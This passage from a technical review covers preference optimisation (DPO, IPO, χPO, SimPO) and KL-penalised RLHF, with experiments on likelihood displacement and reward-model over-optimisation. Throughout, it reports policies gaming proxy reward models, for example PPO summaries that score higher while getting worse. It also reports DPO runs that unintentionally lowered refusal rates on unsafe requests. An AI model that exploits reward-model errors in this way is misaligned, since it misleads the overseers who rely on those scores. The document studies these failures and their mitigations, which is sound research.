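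A second example in the same paper is meant to show that DPO eliminates a response that never wins. But the printed dataset contains only "a beats b" and "b beats a" and omits the third response. Neither loss would have a gradient for that response, so the dataset as printed is probably a mistake.

IPO has drawbacks too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that if the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank the pair the wrong way round. In the running example, C overtakes A only if τ is below about 0.19. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that more evidence for a ranking can also weaken it. Suppose people prefer the first response to the second and the second to the third, and the target for each compared pair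 is 5 nats. IPO puts the first and third 10 nats apart. If a direct comparison of those two also favours the first, the distance shrinks to 6.7 nats, because the new pair has a target of only 5.

IPO's larger limitation is that it restrains only the gap between two responses. At τ = 0.125 the target is 4 nats, so both trained policies in the first table have an IPO loss of exactly zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes both IPO and DPO for this. Like DPO, IPO also needs data that cover the responses the reference can give. Azar and colleagues show that its loss can have infinitely many optima when the data miss some of them.

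### Where the lost probability goes

Fisch and colleagues analyze DPO under the assumption that every response has its own adjustable parameter and appears in only one pair. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. A policy can therefore come close to the minimum while almost always giving responses from outside the dataset. β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change where training ends up.

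A language model shares its parameters across responses, so which of these optima it approaches depends on how it generalises. Fisch and colleagues work this out for a "bag of words" model, which picks each word independently. If the vocabulary is four words that start out equally likely, and "yes yes please" is chosen over "no thanks please", DPO raises the score of "yes" and lowers those of "no" and "thanks". The score of "please" doesn't change, because it appears once in each response. The probability of the chosen response rises from 1.6% to about 7.6%, then falls towards zero as nearly all the probability moves to "yes yes yes", even though the loss improves throughout. Stopping early would help in this case, but the best time to stop differs from pair to pair, and comes sooner when the two responses are similar.

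Real language models show the same pattern. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. Earlier work had blamed long responses, conflicting examples or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO.

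| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The Yes-over-No case is harmless because the probability went to the same answer with different capitals or spacing. In the other cases, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The researchers trace this to how a model scores each token, which is by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that token. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so what they share, which presumably includes most of their negative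 meaning, cancels out. The remaining direction may point towards "Yes". Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results, as expected if the size of the gap isn't the problem.

The main experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, the model wrote two responses and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Training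 lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one, and probability moved from refusals to compliance.

To find which preference pairs make preferred responses less probable, Razin and colleagues built a similarity score from the model's internal states. They summed the states over each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset. In every model they tested, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. The amount of text the two responses shared barely predicted this drop.

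Razin and colleagues say a fall in the probability of preferred responses may often be harmless in general instruction-following. Some fall is also to be expected, because developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the negative of the forward KL, which can't be positive. Any movement away from such a reference therefore makes its typical responses less likely on average. Whether this is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability, which the loss doesn't measure.

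### Win rates rise and then fall

If DPO restrains the policy only weakly, too much training should eventually make responses worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* with three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the chosen response leads by a set margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

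For all three losses, win rates rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference increased, then peaked and declined. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the runs with the smallest β, and so the weakest constraint, reached their highest win rates after only a quarter of the data. After that, their KL kept growing while their win rates fell. This resembles the over-optimisation that other researchers had found with explicit reward models, though here there is no separate reward model to exploit.

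The researchers borrowed a formula from that earlier work,

win rate ≈ d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

with a and b fitted to the data. The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the experiments support a hump but not this particular formula. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

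At the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than DPO or SLiC did at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO deteriorated little or not at all. These results support Azar and colleagues' case for a finite target, although it can't stop probability from shifting to unseen responses.

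Length could explain the decline in win rate, since people often prefer longer summaries and DPO exaggerates that preference. The researchers added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs. It changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't remove the decline, and they suspect it may have made the decline worse. The weaker models did rely more on length, which explained more of the variation in their log-ratios.

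Developers have to sample responses and judge them to find the peak, because the usual training statistics don't reveal it. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the data constrain the model on unseen responses. To demonstrate this, they trained small networks to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. Training with each of the three losses at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference data. This demonstrates a possible cause, but the summarisation experiments don't show how much it contributed to the decline.

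### Coverage and a stronger penalty

The theory of learning from fixed datasets has a standard measure of this problem. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define a policy's coverage coefficient as

C(π) = E[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], averaged over the policy's own responses

The pairs are assumed to come from the reference, so a large ratio means the policy often gives a response that the data rarely contain. In the running example, the value of C is 1 for the reference, 1.7 for the tilted policy at β = 1, and 20 for a policy that always gives response C.

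The coefficient limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves away from the reference. If the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is ε, the average error on the policy's responses is at most ε × √C(π), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. KL gives no comparable guarantee because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose a policy gives one response 1% of the time and the reference gives it once in ten billion. If the policy's other probabilities shrink slightly to compensate, the KL is only 0.17 nats, but C(π) is about a million. No realistic dataset would contain that response, so the reward model's score for it could be very wrong.

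Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference's responses, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. The DPO derivation still works, and their method, χPO, replaces β log z in the DPO loss with β(z + log z), where z = π/π_ref. It also clips the difference between the two responses' values of this expression so that a single pair can't dominate. The chi-squared term alone wouldn't work because its optimum can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the KL term prevents that.

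If rewards range from 0 to R, a tilted policy can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference. With the extra term, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of 11 instead of 22,000. The running example shows the difference:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 1 | 0.571 | 0.332 | 0.097 |
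| KL | 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

Two penalties restrain the policy more than one does at the same β, so rows with the same β can't be compared fairly. It is more useful to compare β = 1 with β = 0.1. With KL alone, the policy collapses onto C, while with both terms it still gives B almost half the time.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far χPO's reward can fall below that of any rival policy. The bound depends on the rival's coverage, C, and shrinks with the square root of the number of preference pairs. The same guarantee takes about twenty times as much data against a rival with C = 20 as against one with C = 1. The corresponding guarantee for DPO requires data that cover every candidate policy. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a model that can represent the optimum. Its constant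 grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the bound is useful for understanding how the need for data scales but not for deciding how many pairs to collect. The best β depends on the rival's coverage, which nobody knows in advance. The experiments only compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task.

### Repairs

A common fix is to add a term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability, as in supervised fine-tuning. The original SLiC method already included one, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates more than adding the term did. Human-labeled pairs that combined responses from many models didn't cause displacement either.

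The theoretical support for the extra term is weaker. Huang and colleagues prove that the term doesn't guarantee good use of the data unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. The set of policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent isn't convex.

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model that DPO removes. They train it on the preference pairs, then fit the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in the reward model's scores. Those scores are finite, so every pair has a finite target, as in IPO. But the target here depends on how much higher the reward model scores one response than the other. They also tried adding a forward KL penalty and using five reward models with different biases.

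They tested the methods on Reddit summaries, using a separate reward model in place of human judges. This model tended to score longer summaries higher, and the researchers varied how often the longer summary was preferred in the training pairs. When it was preferred half the time or less, every method that used a reward model as its target beat DPO and IPO, and the five-model version generally did best. Ordinary DPO with forward KL added didn't match these methods. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no bias added, the five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons against the starting model, only slightly more than DPO's 64.2%. Reward models therefore seem to help most when the training pairs are misleading, which fits Azar and colleagues' view that a reward model acts as a regulariser.

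Fresh pairs address the leak more directly. In iterative DPO, developers sample new responses from the current policy, label them and train again. In the last row of the first table, two fresh samples would include C 99% of the time, so a labeller could reject it if it were bad. But sampling from the model being trained isn't enough. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs came from the model they trained, and its refusal rate still collapsed. They generated the pairs once, before training, and most contained two nearly identical responses.

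IPO also has versions that sample responses during training, such as IPO-MD, which draws them from a mixture of the current policy and the reference. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its methods on IPO-MD, on the grounds that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to problems with added constraints, such as a safety requirement, and proves a guarantee for the online version of its method without any assumption about coverage. The proof does not show how the method performs on large models.

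Fresh samples from the policy can help even without new preference labels. Raheja and Pochhi describe Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. DPO leaves out this penalty, and computing it requires generating text during training.

Some methods go the other way and remove the reference altogether. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses the loss

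−log σ( b × [ log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l | x)/|y_l| ] − γ )

where |y| is a response's length in tokens, b is a scale factor and γ is a margin. Dividing by length removes the penalty that long responses pay for having more tokens. Unlike DPO, SimPO gives more weight from the first step to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Like DPO, it depends only on a difference, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), another method without a reference, adds a likelihood term on the chosen response.

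SimPO has no reference model in its loss, yet it scored slightly higher than DPO on both chat benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Small learning rates and short training may therefore be much of what keeps these models near their starting point. Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, for example, used a learning rate of 0.0000005 and about 720 updates, and some still went past their best point. The chat benchmarks measure how often a judge model prefers the answers, so they can't show whether SimPO moved further from the starting model or lost abilities they don't test.

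## Does the penalty stop a policy from exploiting its reward model?

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty directly penalises the policy for sampling responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Its weak point is the reward model. Training raises the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, but developers want to raise the true reward, which is the quality that score is meant to measure. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

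Suppose the reward model in the running example is wrong about C, which is really no better than A. The proxy rewards of A, B and C are still 0, 1 and 2, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the average true reward is simply the probability of B. The optimal policies from earlier then look like this:

| β | KL from reference (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
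| 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 2.00 | under 0.001 |

A well-chosen β can limit the damage from the reward model's error on C, but it doesn't correct the error. The highest true reward at any β is 0.40, reached when β is about 0.76 and the KL is 0.47 nats. If the reward model scored C correctly, the policy at β = 0.1 would give B almost every time and earn a true reward of nearly 1.

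### Early evidence from human judges

Stiennon and colleagues found this rise and fall when they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They used PPO with a range of values of β, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With light optimisation the summaries improved. With more, they became worse while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. All these policies were trained with a KL penalty, so the penalty did not prevent exploitation when β was too small.

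The most heavily optimised policy had a KL of about 250 nats. Its summaries were long, poor and full of odd phrasing, though they still gave the gist of the post. The task limited summaries to 48 tokens, so the KL was more than 5 nats per token. A typical token was about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

The problem also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

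Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the square-root relation between reward and KL in chat models with up to 52 billion parameters. They explain it by considering a small change of size ε to the policy. The reward changes in proportion to ε because nobody has optimised the starting policy for it. KL grows in proportion to ε² because it is at its minimum of zero at the starting point. The reward is therefore proportional to √KL as long as the change is small. They also speculated that this relation might set an upper limit on the reward at a given KL.

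To test how far a reward model could be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimised policies against one model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors particular to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both models share. Bai and colleagues also found that crowdworkers' ratings of the policies didn't match the reward models' predictions.

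Their penalty did very little. They used a coefficient of 0.001, and the KL was typically below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.1 points higher is preferred in only 52.5% of comparisons. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

### A large reward model in place of people

Human labels are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to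 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised either with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it defines a new policy whose KL from the reference grows with n.

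With d = √KL, and gold scores measured from the reference's average, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The larger b is, the sooner the decline begins. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve, which Rafailov and colleagues later used for DPO, returns to its starting level at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. This curve can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this flaw, but they fitted worse, extrapolated worse, or needed another coefficient.

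The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fit proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

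Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score then rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy, however far optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer improves them.

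The method also has a limit, which one of their examples shows: a policy that exploits the gold model's own errors would look like a success. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was one about potholes, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

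### The KL of best-of-n

The KL for best-of-n in these experiments comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n uⁿ⁻¹. If each response is rare, this density is also the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference. The KL is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n, which is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n for the best of n, this gives the formula.

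Many papers used the formula as an exact result. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The running example has the same problem, because C is the best response by proxy score and the reference gives it 5% of the time:

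| n | Formula (nats) | True KL in the running example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.00 |

Beirami and colleagues also show when the formula is accurate. If the reference gives no response a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For this bound to be below 0.1 nats at n = 60,000, every response must have a log-probability below about −25. Answers of several sentences are usually this improbable, but a likely two-word answer, such as the one to the riddle, isn't. For prompts with such likely answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference's probability of the chosen response.

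### The penalty as early stopping

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL from the reference model, a policy trained with a penalty got the same gold score as one trained without it and stopped at that KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL.

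The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory predicts. The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, and the penalty pulls training towards that policy. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in the gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

The researchers had some evidence that the result was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. Even without the penalty, PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows its drift from the reference. The researchers couldn't explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

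Even if the penalty works only as early stopping, it can still be useful. With a suitable β, the policy settles at a moderate distance from the reference model, whereas without the penalty, developers have to stop the run at the right moment. In both cases, as with DPO, they need some measure of true quality to know how far the policy should move from the reference model.

### Why KL can't compare methods

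Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model than best-of-n, measured by KL, both to reach the same gold score and before that score began to fall. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference. At equal proxy reward, their labellers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the reference. Beirami and colleagues' correction doesn't remove the difference, since the formula can only overstate the true KL of best-of-n.

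Best-of-n changes the policy only by favouring responses with higher scores. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights thousands of times, and each update can also alter wording or style in ways unrelated to the reward. These changes add to KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. In Gao and colleagues' runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

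A KL that is safe for one method may therefore be too low or too high for another. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL measures optimisation well within a single method but shouldn't be used to compare it across methods.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the best attainable gain in true reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest average divergence the developer allows. The useful amount of KL therefore depends on M.

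The part that depends on K follows from the identity behind the tilted policy. The penalised objective can't exceed β log Z for any policy and any β, so

E_π[r] − β K ≤ β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

for any policy within the budget. Suppose the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The right side is then μ + σ²/(2β), which gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ β K + σ²/(2β)

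This holds for every positive β, and the right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). A policy can therefore average at most two standard deviations above the reference at 2 nats, and at most four at 8 nats.

For normally distributed rewards, this confirms Bai and colleagues' guess that reward rises at most linearly with √KL, even when the policy changes a lot. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit. The best of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean at a KL of 1.84 nats, where the limit for any policy is 1.92. The argument depends on thin tails, so the limit can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

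The part of the limit that depends on M comes from how much information the comparisons provide. M pairs contain at most 2M responses, and the data give no information about the quality of any other response. Aouad and colleagues assume that each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one, and the maximum of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The researchers also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when both K and the amount of relevant data are large. The same rate holds if the labels are noisy.

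In this theory, going over budget neither helps nor harms. The proxy in the construction is the average true reward given the data, so raising it never lowers the true reward on average. The law describes the height of the peak, and the fall after it comes from reward models that use their data less well than this proxy does.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote the responses, and the researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and either applied best-of-n or reweighted them to approximate the tilted policy. They recorded the highest average gold score each method reached. In some runs they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels.

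They then fitted a straight line to the peak gold score against each of √log M, log M, √M and M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the fit explains, for the settings in which √log M and log M were hardest to tell apart.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
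| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between √log M and log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a significance test showed no difference between the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The test favoured √log M for both larger proxies with exact labels, where its R² was 0.970 to 0.989. The two are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, √log M departs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise, and each fit uses ten reward models.

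The experiment also can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts, because the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results are also limited because the researchers didn't train a policy and again used a model in place of people. The gold scores weren't normally distributed for any of the four prompts they checked, so the close fit doesn't depend on the scores being exactly normal.

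The law implies that the KL budget K should grow with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should rise by about 1.2 to 2.3 nats, depending on whether the lower or the upper bound is closer to the truth. The gain from extra data is correspondingly small. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the upper bound by only 37%. The law can't determine the budget itself, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. A developer could find the best KL by human evaluation at one dataset size and use the law to adjust it for another. For reinforcement learning, even this adjustment is uncertain, because an unknown part of the KL is unrelated to the reward.

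### Penalties compared with better rewards

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that KL control doesn't correct a wrong reward, since a policy kept closer to the reference still maximises that reward. The alternative is to make the reward estimate more conservative for responses the reward model can't score reliably.

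Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, compared a KL penalty with a pessimistic reward model. They took an ordinary reward model and trained it further to narrow the score gap between its own best-of-n picks and the reference model's responses, while still predicting the human preferences in the data. A response then keeps a high score only if those preferences support it. They then trained policies with PPO to summarize Reddit posts, using each reward model with and without a KL penalty, and measured how often the policies' summaries beat human-written ones.

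| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward, the policy was useful when trained with the penalty and ruined without it. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the run without a penalty had gone far past any sensible stopping point, and nobody tested it at 9 nats. With the pessimistic reward, the policy did well at 114 nats, so a large KL isn't harmful in itself. But its win rate was almost the same as with the ordinary reward and a penalty. The experiment shows that a pessimistic reward can replace the penalty, but gives little evidence that it works better.

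*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for correcting the reward model. As the policy changes, the method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. In summarisation experiments with a gold reward model, tuning β improved ordinary PPO, but its best gold score and its gold score at a given KL were still lower than the corrected method's.

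Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses whose scores differ between them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two common versions. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, which prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but can be too conservative. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score a response at 2, 2 and −1, the lowest score is −1, the average is 1, and the average minus half the variance is 0.

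*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats these rules as versions of a single pessimistic reward, used in the usual KL-penalised objective. The standard formula for such a reward is −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], where E averages over the reward models. A very large τ gives the average score and a very small one gives the minimum. At τ = 1, the three scores above give 0.004, almost the same as the variance rule. Developers can use both methods together, because the ensemble adjusts the reward while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

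Ensembles of reward models don't help with errors that all their members share. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better when their members start from different pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even then all the members share some failures.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use a single reward model and look for responses with fragile scores. Their training method, like GRPO, compares each response's score with the average of its group. They calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move each response across that average, and give less weight in the update to responses that need only a small change. In their tests, a stronger KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference but also limited its exploration.

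On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, Ono and colleagues' method had a win rate of 60.0%, as judged by a gold reward model, compared with 6.1% for an uncertainty-weighted ensemble. Such a low figure suggests that the ensemble run collapsed. Ono and colleagues themselves note that Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' set-up, so the result probably reflects this particular run more than ensembles in general.

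Bai and colleagues tested whether it helps to collect fresh comparisons on newer policies' responses, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. They compared two policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons in total. One used only the original data, and the other used an even mixture of the original data, comparisons of best-of-n responses and comparisons of newer policies' responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

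Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the predicted gold score rises by b d log k, or about 1.4 b d for four rounds. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail when the rounds become very short.

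## Can behaviour change greatly while KL stays small?

It can, because KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses. Suppose the reference gives some output once in a million responses. Training raises that to one in a hundred and leaves the proportions among all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

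The output is now 10,000 times as common, yet the KL divergence is less than a tenth of a nat. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the target Ziegler and colleagues used in one of their tasks, the policy could give this output 76% of the time.

Averaging over prompts has the same effect. If the policy always gives the output on one prompt in a thousand and matches the reference on the rest, the KL is 13.8 nats on those prompts but only 0.014 nats averaged over all prompts.

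Whenever the output appears, reinforcement learning still subtracts a penalty of 9.2β from its score, because its log-ratio is 9.2. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 points. How common a rare output becomes therefore depends on how highly the reward model scores it.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. A distribution has a light tail if the chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, as in the normal distribution. The tail is heavy if that chance falls more slowly than every exponential, as in a power law such as 1/x³.

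Their first theorem shows that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. To raise the average reward by about c or more, a policy can produce responses that score above a high threshold t with frequency c/t, since each of them scores at least t. The KL is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the reference's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises.

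This table gives the cost in nats for c = 10 and three kinds of tail:

| Threshold t | New frequency | Power law (1/x³) | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
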